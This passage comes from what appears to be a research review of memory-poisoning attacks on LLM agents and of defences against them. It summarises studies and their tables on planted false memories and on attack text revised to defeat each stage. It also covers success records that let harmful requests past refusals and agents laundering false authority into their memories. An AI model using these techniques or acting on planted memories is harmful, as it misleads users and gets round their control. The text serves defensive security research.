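The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives about 0.40. Claude saved far fewer of the false preferences (64.2%) but acted more often on the ones it retrieved. Comparing the two models by injection rate alone would make Claude look much safer here, even though the estimated risk is about the same.

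The product of the rates would be exact if each rate were measured only on claims that had survived the previous stage. Pulipaka and colleagues instead measured the stages separately, partly to find out where attacks fail and partly because Claude had saved so few claims about agent actions that they would have learned very little from testing only those. The usage rate can therefore include claims that a given model would have refused to save. If a model refuses the most blatant claims, the ones it saves may be easier or harder to act on than average.

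Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated end-to-end rates with the stages coupled. For related conversations, these ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across the six models, close to the 39% to 78% obtained by multiplying the stage rates. Multiplying is less accurate for agent tasks, where it gives 79% for GPT-5.4, but the coupled rates ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across the models. For unrelated requests, the whole attack worked at most 1% of the time in conversations and at most 5% in agent tasks.

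Zang and colleagues give another reason to treat the stages as connected. Their attack identifies the stage that is blocking success and revises the text to get past it, instead of improving each stage separately. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, it changed the agent's behaviour 19.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier attack. On systems it had not been tuned for, the advantage was 16 points.

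### How much salience could add

Given these results, salience can have little effect through retrieval. Related requests already retrieve the note at least 90% of the time, so alarming words can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points. Unrelated requests leave more room for an increase, but even if every one of them retrieved an alarming note, the note would change no more than 6% of those conversations at the usage rates in this experiment. The effect is small because the note is rarely relevant to such requests, as when a warning about a failed airline is retrieved for a dinner recipe.

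This argument has two gaps. The false memories were things like brand preferences, political views and working habits, so the usage rates may not hold for frightening news, which a model might mention unprompted. The experiment also retrieved memories by relevance, whereas a system that scores them for importance or emotion can rank an irrelevant note first.

### Attacks on similarity search

Since relevance matters so much, an attacker can aim for it directly. Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, attacked memory systems that use similarity search to retrieve a fixed number of memories, k:

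R(q, M) = the k memories m in M with the highest cos(φ(q), φ(m))

Here φ turns a text into an embedding, and the cosine is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. But two texts can have similar embeddings even when they disagree. For example, "The project succeeded" and "The project failed" share a topic and most of their words, so a question about the project is likely to retrieve both.

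The researchers tested this attack on a set of long conversations and questions about them. In the first version, the attacker knows what the user and the agent have talked about but not what the user will ask, and plants altered copies of existing memories. Each copy contradicts the original, states that nothing is known about the topic, tells the model not to answer, or shuffles the original's words. In the second version, the attacker knows the question and plants a memory that repeats it with a false answer.

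In the four kinds of attack on Mem0 for which the researchers counted retrievals, Mem0 retrieved at least one planted memory for more than 98% of questions. The researchers scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Planting one false memory per question lowered the score by 40% to 52% on both memory systems tested, Mem0 and A-MEM. Retrieving more memories improved answers when the store was clean but usually made them worse during an attack, because it brought in more planted memories.

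The altered copies did much more damage on one system than on the other. The table shows how much the score fell with Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters.

| Planted copy | A-MEM | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to give information, in absolute terms | 27.1% | 71.5% |
| The same kind of instruction, in plainer terms | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| Flat statement that nothing is known | 13.9% | 72.9% |
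| Contradiction | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| Shuffled words | 6.3% | 38.4% |

The first two rows are a rare comparison of forceful and plain wording, and the forceful version did slightly more damage on both systems. But on Mem0, a calm statement that nothing was known did as much harm as either. Shuffled words, which carry no urgency or emotion and almost no meaning, still lowered Mem0's score by more than a third.

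An outsider would struggle to repeat the first version of this attack, because the attacker has to see past conversations and plant a false copy of each memory. The models were also small by late-2026 standards, with 3 to 27 billion parameters.

### When the model already knows the answer

A false note influences an agent's answer more when the model cannot answer the question on its own. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, stored false facts in an agent's memory and then gave the agent 266 multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and computer networks. They counted how often its answers differed from those it had given with clean memory.

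GPT-5.4 mini changed at most 0.9% of its answers in any subject, and GPT-4o mini at most 3.1%. The two smaller open models were less stable, with Gemma 2 changing between 4.5% and 10.2% of its answers and Phi-3 between 17.3% and 34.5%. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they slightly overstate the harm.

The stronger models already knew most of the material, and GPT-5.4 mini answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in each subject. A model has no such knowledge of its user's favourite brand, which may explain the much higher usage rates in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment. News about an airline is more like the brand than the exam question, because if the supposed collapse is more recent than the model's training data, the model has to look it up or trust the note.

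### One poisoned result, many later sessions

The experiments so far test a single later request, but a persistent agent keeps working and writing new memories. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through long sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attack text appeared once, at the end of a tool's output in the first session, and the attacker did nothing more. The text contained instructions that served an attacker's aim, not a false claim about the world, so the results apply only loosely to cases like the airline story.

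The main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, each staying within one field. The researchers ran them with GPT-5.6 Luna on five memory systems. A second model, which knew how each memory system worked, then revised the attack text over several rounds of practice. The table shows the share of all later sessions in which the agent retrieved at least part of the attack text and the share in which it did what the attacker wanted.

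| Memory system | Retrieved, original text | Carried out, original text | Retrieved, revised text | Carried out, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 93.4% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 92.8% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 72.2% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 71.7% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 30.6% | 9.3% |

Graphiti saved some form of the attack text in 98% of sequences but returned it in only a third of later sessions. It keeps full records of past sessions but retrieves short facts about how things are related. In one banking sequence that the researchers inspected, the full record contained the attack text word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it.

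Revising the text had a much larger effect on whether the agent acted on it than on whether it was retrieved. Letta retrieved the revised text only slightly more often, but the agent acted on it in 64% of the sessions where it was retrieved, compared with 24% for the original. For A-MEM, the share rose from 23% to 47%. The revision process could change everything about the text at once, and the researchers did not sort the changes into urgency, emotion and relevance, so it is unclear which of these helped.

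Relevance still mattered in longer sequences that mixed all four fields. Agents sometimes carried out a banking attack during travel or office work, but less often than during banking. The attack text returned less often in the other fields, and agents were much less likely to follow it when it did.

### Fading and crowding out

Some of the mixed sequences lasted up to 60 sessions. On four of the five memory systems, the attack weakened over time, as later sessions retrieved the planted text less often and the agent carried it out less often. The fifth, Letta, keeps a small core memory permanently in the model's context, and the attack still affected about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later.

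The agent was better protected in another test, where its memory started with about 50 harmless conversations. With Letta, it retrieved the attack text in only 8% of later sessions, down from 56%, and never acted on it. The harmless memories may already have occupied the core memory. A-MEM and Memora also retrieved the text much less often, but when they did, the agent followed it about as readily as before.

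This helps long-standing users, because a false note about an airline has to compete with records of years of real trips. The protection is weaker over a long period. With Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later sessions when the store was well filled, but 45% of sequences included at least one affected session, and an attacker who wants a single bad booking needs only one.

### Memories labelled as successes or failures

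Agents also store records of past tasks, usually labeled as successes or failures. These labels are positive or negative, but they are not emotional in the way that a story about stranded families is.

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted records that present unsafe shortcuts as proven successes. The agent runs code from a document that looks like ordinary project notes, and the code creates a store with 100 harmless records and 10 unsafe ones, such as a record of skipping a data check and marking it as passed. This attacker is stronger than most in this field, since the agent has to execute the attacker's code. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records retrieved (48%) were unsafe, though unsafe records made up only 9% of the store.

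The success label may not have contributed to this result. The search compared words and meanings, not whether tasks had gone well, and the researchers had written the unsafe records to resemble common requests. They did not test the same records without the label, and they measured only what the agent retrieved, not whether it then took the unsafe shortcuts.

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) directly varied the task outcome recorded in memory. One agent asks another to install a tool that steals a decoy file. Before the request arrives, the receiving agent's memory gets a record of an earlier task of the same type, marked as a success or a failure. Some runs include one record of each. Han ran each version 80 times across four setups, using DeepSeek V4-Pro.

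| Record in memory | Harmful request got past the model's refusal | Decoy file stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| None | 40.0% | not reported for these runs as a group |
| Success, then failure | 41.2% | 17.5% |
| Failure, then success | 43.8% | 26.2% |
| Success | 81.2% | 67.5% |

One success recorded in memory roughly doubled the rate at which the harmful request got through, and one recorded failure cut that rate to nearly zero. The success record outweighed a warning that messages from other agents were untrusted. In one setup with that warning, the harmful request got through 10% of the time without a memory and 80% with the success record.

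Han calls this the effect of "memory valence", but a simpler explanation is that the agent follows precedent. A record that a task succeeded is both a positive label and evidence that the agent has done the task before without trouble. To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the outcome fixed and vary whether it is described in warm, neutral or distressed language.

The result still gives some reason to doubt that negative memories are the dangerous ones. Some designs give unpleasant memories extra weight in retrieval, as people seem to do. In Han's test, that weighting would have brought back the memories of failure, and those memories made the agent safer. But an attacker could also plant a false record of failure to make an agent refuse something harmless, such as booking with a reliable airline.

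### Why corrections only partly work on people

People often keep using a false claim after learning that it is false, a tendency psychologists call the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained cans of paint and gas cylinders. A later message corrected this, saying that the closet had been empty.

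When Johnson and Seifert then asked about the fire, many readers still used the paint and gas to explain it. An immediate correction worked no better than a later one, so the conclusions readers drew before a late correction do not fully explain the effect. The paint and gas did not have the same lasting influence when they were mentioned only in passing, without a role in causing the fire. The correction worked better when it supplied another cause, such as arson. A denial alone leaves the event unexplained, and people seem to prefer a false explanation to none.

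An attacker would want to know whether an emotional claim is harder to correct than a dull one. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Joe Apai (2011) tested this in *Terrorists Brought Down the Plane!—No, Actually It Was a Technical Fault*. In three experiments, people read a report that first blamed an invented plane crash on either terrorists or bad weather, then withdrew that explanation and blamed a faulty fuel tank.

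The terrorist version affected how readers said they felt, but in all three experiments the withdrawn explanation kept about the same influence whether it was terrorism or the weather. The emotion was moderate, similar to that of ordinary news, so a more upsetting explanation might have a different effect. Still, this design puts the emotion in the false claim itself, unlike most of the experiments on misleading questions, and the results give no support to the idea that emotional claims are especially hard to correct.

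### Deleting a note and its descendants

A user can delete a note from an agent's memory, which isn't possible with a reader's memory of the paint and gas cylinders. The model's weights never changed, so once the note is deleted, the claim stops influencing later sessions, provided it exists nowhere else in the store.

The difficulty is that a claim may exist elsewhere in the store. Yang and colleagues checked whether each piece of retrieved attack text came from the memories written in the first session or from later ones. With the revised text, later memories were among the sources in 37% to 63% of the sessions where the attack text came back, depending on the memory system. The spread has a simple explanation:

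1. The agent retrieves the planted memory and acts on it.
2. At the end of the session, the memory system saves what the agent did and said.
3. A later search finds the new record, which now looks like part of the agent's own working history.

The test software removed retrieved memories from each session's record before saving it, so that old memories would not simply be copied. The attack text still spread through what the agent did with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can also make an instruction look like an established requirement.

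Yang and colleagues did not test deletion, but their figures indicate that deleting only the original entries after many sessions would leave later copies in place. Among sessions that retrieved the revised attack text, 18% on Graphiti, 13% on A-MEM and under 1% on Letta got it from later memories alone. Deleting the original entries early would help more, since it would remove them before the agent could act on them and write about them.

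Conclusions that the agent draws from a false claim are harder to find than copies of it, because they may not mention the claim. A search for the original claim could easily miss them unless the system keeps pointers from each conclusion to its sources, as the simulated town's software did.

### Adding a contradiction instead

A system can also leave the false note in place and add a correct one, but the agent may still rely on the false one. In Piehl and colleagues' attack, the correct memories were often still in the store, yet a false answer next to them lowered scores by 40% or more. The model may not see both versions, depending on the question and on how many memories the system retrieves. If the system retrieves only the report of the airline's collapse, a note saying that the airline is flying normally cannot help.

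Han's mixed records suggest that a success and a failure can offset each other when the model sees both. In three of the four setups, the pair returned the agent to roughly the rate it had with no memory. The order in which they entered memory made little difference, so the agent was not simply trusting the latest record. In the fourth setup, which had only a weak warning label, the harmful request still got through 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% without memory. Each setup had only 20 runs per condition, so the exception may be partly chance.

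Outside evidence, like the staff directory in Kwon's experiment, can do better if the agent consults it. Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that a correction might also work better than a flat denial if it explained the false report, for example by saying that the airline had cancelled flights for two days because of a strike. This would have to be tested separately on language models, which do not need an explanation in the way people seem to.

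### Groups that keep a false claim alive

A planted claim is much harder to delete once it has spread beyond the agent's own memory. In 2026, an investigation in China found that paid services had published many articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* and build a small artificial version of the problem.

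Their main setup has six agents. One promotes a false claim, for example that an invented product belongs to some category, and the other five have no instruction to favour it. In each of ten rounds, every agent searches a simulated web, reads messages from its neighbours, decides whether to accept the claim, and updates a private memory. Agents that accept the claim also publish an article supporting it, which the others can find in the next round.

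The ten models in the study accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when asked about them with no other input. When all the agents could talk to one another, acceptance among the five ordinary agents at the end of the ten rounds ranged from 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Qwen3-32B. More plausible claims spread further. On four Qwen models, acceptance averaged 97.8% for highly plausible claims and 82.4% for those the researchers classed as impossible. The researchers did not vary how emotional the claims were.

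In a test with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers removed the promoting agent after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Acceptance persisted without it, and five rounds later had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. When the promoting agent instead stayed active for all ten rounds, it gained at most 2.6 points more.

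This result doesn't show that private memory alone made the claim persist, because the false articles stayed online and agents that had accepted the claim kept writing new ones. Each agent therefore saw new apparent evidence in every round. This setup is realistic, and it suggests that deleting one agent's false memory might achieve little, because the agent could read the same claim again the next day, perhaps in an article by another agent it had convinced.

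Corrections partly worked. Without intervention, 84.4% of the ordinary agents still accepted the claim at the end. When Yu and colleagues added articles refuting it to the simulated web from the sixth round, the figure fell to 57.1%. When they sent a correction directly to every agent, the figure was 27.8%, and the share of claims that all five agents accepted fell from 81.5% to 10.9%.

The direct message probably worked better because no agent could miss it. Each search returned only three pages, so articles that supported the claim could fill the results and leave out a refutation. A search of a crowded memory store can miss a corrected note for the same reason. But more than a quarter of the agents that received the correction directly still accepted the false claim.

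## Defences and what they cost

Corrections only partly work once a false claim has spread, so most defences try to stop it earlier. A system can intervene when the agent reads and saves the claim, while it is stored, when a search retrieves it, or just before the agent acts on it. Because these defences usually can't check directly whether a claim is true, they judge it by its wording, source or fit with other memories. As a result, they also lose some true memories or interrupt the user.

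### Telling the model what not to save

The cheapest defence is an instruction not to save things from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four versions:

- **Short instruction.** The system prompt tells the assistant not to form memories from text planted in outside content.
- **Optimised instruction.** An automatic search repeatedly rewrites that instruction to make it hold up against evasive attacks.
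- **Marked text.** The software wraps outside content in tags that label it untrusted and adds a strict reminder not to save anything from it.
- **Both.** The system combines marked text with the short instruction.

They tested each version against their original attack and an adapted one, which they produced by rerunning the attack search with access to the defended prompt. The table shows the percentage of false preferences each model saved with its own memory tool under the original attack, then under the adapted one. "None" means that the model saved no false preferences under either attack.

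| Model | No defence | Short instruction | Optimised instruction | Marked text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8, 93.2 | 0.0, 2.6 | 69.6, 84.0 | 16.0, 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6, 90.4 | 1.2, 15.2 | 4.6, 4.8 | 1.8, 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0, 6.6 | none | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | none | none | none | 0.0, 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6, 98.8 | 6.2, 64.6 | 4.8, 3.2 | 3.4, 3.0 |
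| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4, 96.6 | 0.4, 25.2 | 78.8, 67.4 | 68.2, 56.4 |

The optimised instruction reduced the share of false preferences saved by Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%. Marked text held up much better on Kimi but barely worked on DeepSeek, where the optimised instruction was the better choice. Developers therefore can't choose a defence for one model based on another model's results.

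The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, as it did against Claude with the short instruction. The search doesn't always find the best attack, so a low figure in the table means only that this search found no strong attack.

With either kind of instruction, the models still reliably saved what users directly asked them to save. That check doesn't cover useful information that arrives in a document, such as a new departure time in an airline's email. An assistant that strictly obeyed a rule against saving from documents would not save it.

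### Scanning for hostile text

A scanner can search a document for an attack before the assistant reads it. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tested, built on Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the attack text. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models while the models read clean and poisoned documents. The classifiers ranked a poisoned document above a clean one 93% to 99% of the time, but this method needs access to the model's internals.

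A scanner has less to detect in a plain false statement than in their attack text, which asked the assistant to save something. Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt-injection detectors on a wider range of attacks and on harmless text. The table shows the percentage of each that the detectors flagged.

| Detector | All attacks | Harmless text | Commands and repeated claims | False facts, records and procedures |
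|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |

PromptArmor did best but missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it flagged attacks.

Forceful wording can make an attack easier for these detectors to catch. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote the same attacks as firm directives and as polite requests or plain false statements. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4 mini, caught 85% of the directives but only 6% of the others. Torres et al. noticed that the model tended to treat authoritative language as a sign of an attack. They did not test distressing wording.

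### Checking a claim against its source

A-MAC screens candidate memories mainly for usefulness, so a wrong date can score as well as the right one. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, instead check whether the source supports the candidate. A model rates the support several times on a scale from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and the system saves the candidate if the average is high enough:

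(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ τ

Each s is one rating, K is the number of ratings and τ is the threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. These settings took about a third of a second per fact.

Half of the candidate facts in the tests were wrong. On short invented texts, the check reduced the share of wrong facts among those saved to 1.2% and kept every correct one. It did worse on real conversations. On one set, 34.1% of the saved facts were still wrong, and the check rejected 42% of the correct ones. On another, where people stated facts about themselves explicitly, 36.7% of the saved facts were wrong, but the check rejected only 7% of the correct ones. The check works badly when the evidence is implicit or spread over many messages, as it often is in conversation.

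Zhang and Li designed this check to catch a model's own mistakes and did not test it against attackers. A page that falsely reports an airline's collapse supports a note saying the airline has collapsed. The check might do better at catching a note that turns "may have stopped flying" into "has stopped flying", because the page supports only the weaker claim. Most errors in their tests were things like wrong numbers and names, so it isn't clear how well the check would catch a lost hedge.

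In the conversation tests, the system also searched its memory for supporting evidence. This could protect a correct note about an airline's timetable from a false claim that contradicted it, but it could also block a real timetable change. The same conflict between stability and plasticity arises whenever an agent updates a memory.

### What strict screening costs

Torres and colleagues measured how well defences protected agents and how much usefulness the agents lost. They sent attacks by email and calendar invitation to five memory systems, each running on four models. Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks got into memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

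They then tried three saving policies. The lightest has a model decide whether the information looks useful. The strictest has it complete a seven-item checklist, which covers possible harm, source, contradictions and verifiability, among other things. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The middle policy uses four ratings from 0 to 1:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

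- u is how useful the information is likely to be.
- r is how reliable it seems.
- o describes the origin, from 1 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source.
- t is the type of content, from 1 for an instruction to 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact.

The system saves a candidate if its usefulness score U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score V is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has a V of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the system rejects it.

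A report that an airline has collapsed counts as a fact, so its V is 0 whatever its source. If the model rates the report's reliability at 0 and its usefulness (u) at a moderate 0.5, U is 0.3 and the system rejects it. If urgent wording leads the model to rate the news as essential, u rises to 1 and U to 0.6, and the system saves it. Under this policy, an unreliable claim can enter memory just because it seems important. A false change of email address would also pass the vulnerability test easily, because contact details have a t of only 0.1.

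The middle policy still let most attacks into memory. It did best on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where about 70% got through. A-MAC let in 84% on average. The strictest policy admitted 15% on three of the models but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed unable to follow the long checklist.

Torres and colleagues also had a model screen memories at retrieval and drop any that were irrelevant, contained instructions, contradicted trusted information or made unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With the strictest policy and this screen, attacks changed the agent's behaviour on average 20% of the time on Llama and less than 12% on the three other models.

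Defending against poisoning reduced measured performance only slightly in a simulated working week, in which agents recalled facts and carried out tasks involving contacts, deadlines and meetings. For the memory system that Torres and colleagues examined in most detail, the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was larger with Llama, because it also blocked legitimate memories.

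That is encouraging, but the attackers did not know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights by intuition. Their utility test also had no separate category for true warnings from unfamiliar senders, which a strict policy seems most likely to reject.

### Keeping a memory tied to its origin

A doubtful claim that gets past a filter does less harm if the note still shows where it came from. In one of Kwon's tests, just telling the memory writer to keep hedges and attributions prevented most wrong approvals. A developer could also keep the original sentence next to each rewritten note, though this takes more storage and makes prompts longer.

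*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) explains why a memory's source matters even when its claim is true. A memory system may store a stranger's suggestion and a user's instruction as notes that look the same, and the agent then gives both the same authority. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes software that records each memory's source, trust level and history of rewriting. Before the agent acts, the software links this record to the details the memory supplied, such as the recipient of a payment. A memory from an outside source can still provide background, but it cannot authorise a purchase or a deletion by itself.

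Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which text can lose its untrusted origin. The agent may summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may plant several copies that look like independent agreement. Louck calls these forms of laundering and states the requirement for a defence as an inequality:

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

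D(x) is the authority the system gives to memory x, on a scale from untrusted content through the agent's own notes to trusted sources. τ is any sequence of those three transformations. The inequality means laundering can never raise a memory's authority.

Louck's system enforces this with labels based on how information arrived, never on what it says:

1. Information from the user or a trusted tool can support an action.
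2. The agent's own notes can inform it but cannot authorise an important action.
3. Content from an untrusted source has no authority to act.
4. Anything derived from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one.

A note based on a travel forum therefore stays untrusted no matter how often the agent rewrites it. The rule is deliberately cautious and will sometimes label good information as untrusted. If the agent takes a flight number from a blog and looks it up with the airline's tool, the result inherits the blog's untrusted label even though the airline supplied it.

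The labels also have to be right. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's false statements will still carry a trusted label.

### Trust scores, decay and existing memories

An agent that already holds correct memories is harder to mislead. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers questions from medical records. The attacker, an ordinary user of a shared system, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about a different patient.

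With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six correct records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, it worked 7% of the time on GPT-4o mini and never on Llama. Retrieving more records weakened this protection. With ten in context instead of three, the attack worked 38% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 27% on Llama.

This protection requires no extra resources, but it takes time to build and covers only subjects the agent already knows about. A travel assistant with records of years of trips in its memory may still have no information about whether a particular airline is solvent.

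Sunil and colleagues also tested a trust score. The system rates each candidate memory from 0 to 1, partly by checking for dangerous code and known attack phrases. The score then falls with age, and the system ignores memories whose score gets too low. The results went wrong in opposite directions:

- On GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, harmless ones included, so the agent remembered nothing.
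- On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave every one a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned.

At a typical cut-off, the retrieval filter would have removed none of the 54. The scoring also used the dataset's correct answers, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the system measured the model's confidence, which well-phrased attacks can raise.

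Decay also weakens memories according to their age, which is a poor guide to whether they are true. It would eventually weaken a false report about an airline, but also an accurate note about the user's nut allergy.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Louck used a model to score how malicious laundered attacks and legitimate memories were. A threshold that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of the attacks, and the only threshold that blocked every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

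A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to and treats outliers as suspicious. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), it works against attacks that plant only a few entries but fails when an attacker fills the store with consistent false ones, because those become the consensus. Torres and colleagues add that it doesn't suit stores of plain facts, which have no reasoning to compare.

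### Choosing which memories reach the model

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGate, a small neural network that adjusts the memory search so that fewer inappropriate memories, including true ones, reach the model. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o mini, MemGate reduced how often memories from one area of life leaked into another, from 27.0% to 3.5%. The success rate of attacks that used planted background stories to justify harmful requests fell from 16.8% to 4.4%. The agent's score on a test of ordinary recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

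Like the topic check in *PsychoAgent*, this should help less against a false claim that is relevant to the user's request.

In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) had a model judge what kind of information each retrieved memory contained and how well supported it was. Fixed rules then determined whether the memory could enter the context and for what purpose. One of their designs splits memories into parts. For instance, "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" contains a preference, which the system can use, and a factual claim that may be wrong.

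The test used ordinary memories, not attacks. The table compares this design with inserting every retrieved memory, on 300 examples per task.

| Failure | All memories inserted | Selected parts only |
|---|---|---|
| A stored preference distorted a factual answer | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| A preference affected a request it didn't apply to | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| A stored claim overrode better evidence | 91.7% | 84.0% |
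| The agent ignored a preference it should have used | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Liu and Ding's design reduced most failures but ignored useful preferences more often. Before the test, they had set targets of at least a ten-point overall improvement and no more than a three-point loss of accuracy on any task. The design missed both targets, improving the overall failure rate by 8.8 points and losing 6.0 points on personalisation.

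The third row is the most worrying for memory poisoning, because the agent had evidence that contradicted the memory and still followed the memory most of the time. Liu and Ding also tried two ways of labelling the same memories for the model and found no reliable difference. Without any memory, the error disappeared, but so did almost all personalisation. Keeping a false claim out of the context therefore seems to matter more than labelling it carefully.

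### A second source before important actions

The last chance to stop a false memory is just before the agent pays, cancels or sends something. Louck's system checks the detail that matters most, such as the recipient of a payment, and asks whether an untrusted memory suggested it. If so, the agent may go ahead only in one of two cases:

- At least two independent trusted sources support the detail. Copies of the same web page don't count.
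- The user approves that exact action. The approval works once and becomes invalid if the recipient or amount changes.

Louck compared this defence with other kinds on eight models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead, with and without laundering, and how the system treated legitimate actions.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate action with two sources, allowed | Legitimate action without them, carried out unasked |
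|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracing how a memory was derived | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Access control that assumes memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority tied to origin | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck also ran the system on Mem0, where half of the attacks had succeeded without it. The system stopped every attack and allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

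The zeros follow from the design of the test. The rule forbids an agent to act on uncorroborated, untrusted content, and the test counts how often the agent does so, so the count must be zero if the labels are right and the code works. The figures on legitimate actions are more informative. When Louck removed the option of corroboration, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks the agent completed properly fell from 96% to 77%.

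The main drawback is interruptions. An agent that has learned something true from an untrusted page has to ask the user before acting on it, unless two trusted sources confirm it. Requiring three sources would make these requests more frequent. People who see many requests may start to approve them without reading them, which would weaken the protection.

The rule also doesn't cover advice. If the assistant believes an airline has collapsed, the rule should stop it from cancelling the user's ticket, but not from leaving the airline out of a list of suggested flights. Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defence, including this one.

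*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that even when content is tied to its origin, an agent can still reuse a genuine message from the user or overlook one. For example, a user might agree to cancel a flight and then change their mind. If a summary keeps only the first message, the agent has a real approval that no longer applies. The paper's system therefore requires all of the user's messages, in order.

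Agents can also invent permissions without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) found that memory writers recorded false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Agents acted on recorded false authority 99.0% of the time. Memory safeguards reduced the problem but sometimes blocked legitimate actions.

### Ideas from research on people

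Psychologists have tried several ways to protect people from misinformation. Adapting these methods to software gives some proposed designs for handling salience, but their effectiveness as defences has not been measured. A warning may lead a person to pay closer attention or think again, whereas an agent needs a specific step that does the equivalent.

**Warnings.** Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982), in *Inducing Resistance to Misleading Information*, found that people resisted false details better if they were warned just before reading the misleading text, but they also read it more slowly. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to Protect Eyewitness Memory Against the Misinformation Effect*, pooled experiments on warnings given after the misleading text and found that these warnings cut the effect to less than half its size on average.

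Instructions in the system prompt already act as a warning before reading. A warning given afterwards could be more precise for an agent than for a person. If a news site withdraws its report about an airline, the system could find every note based on that report and mark each one as withdrawn. This depends on good provenance records, including links from the agent's conclusions back to their sources. A vague label would probably do less, since marking a note "unverified" worked only partly in Kwon's experiments.

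**Inoculation** means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos, including one about emotionally manipulative language, and found that people who watched them became better at spotting the techniques. But *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), a reanalysis of studies of inoculation games, found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, true or false.

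Dash and colleagues retrained PIGuard on memory attacks, which raised the share of plausible attacks it caught from 18.3% to 46.7%. The share of harmless text it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3%. A memory writer given examples of alarming lies could similarly start rejecting alarming truths, so its developer should include examples of both and measure how many of each it saves.

**Delayed judgement.** In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), people judged headlines quickly and then reconsidered them. With time to think, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones.

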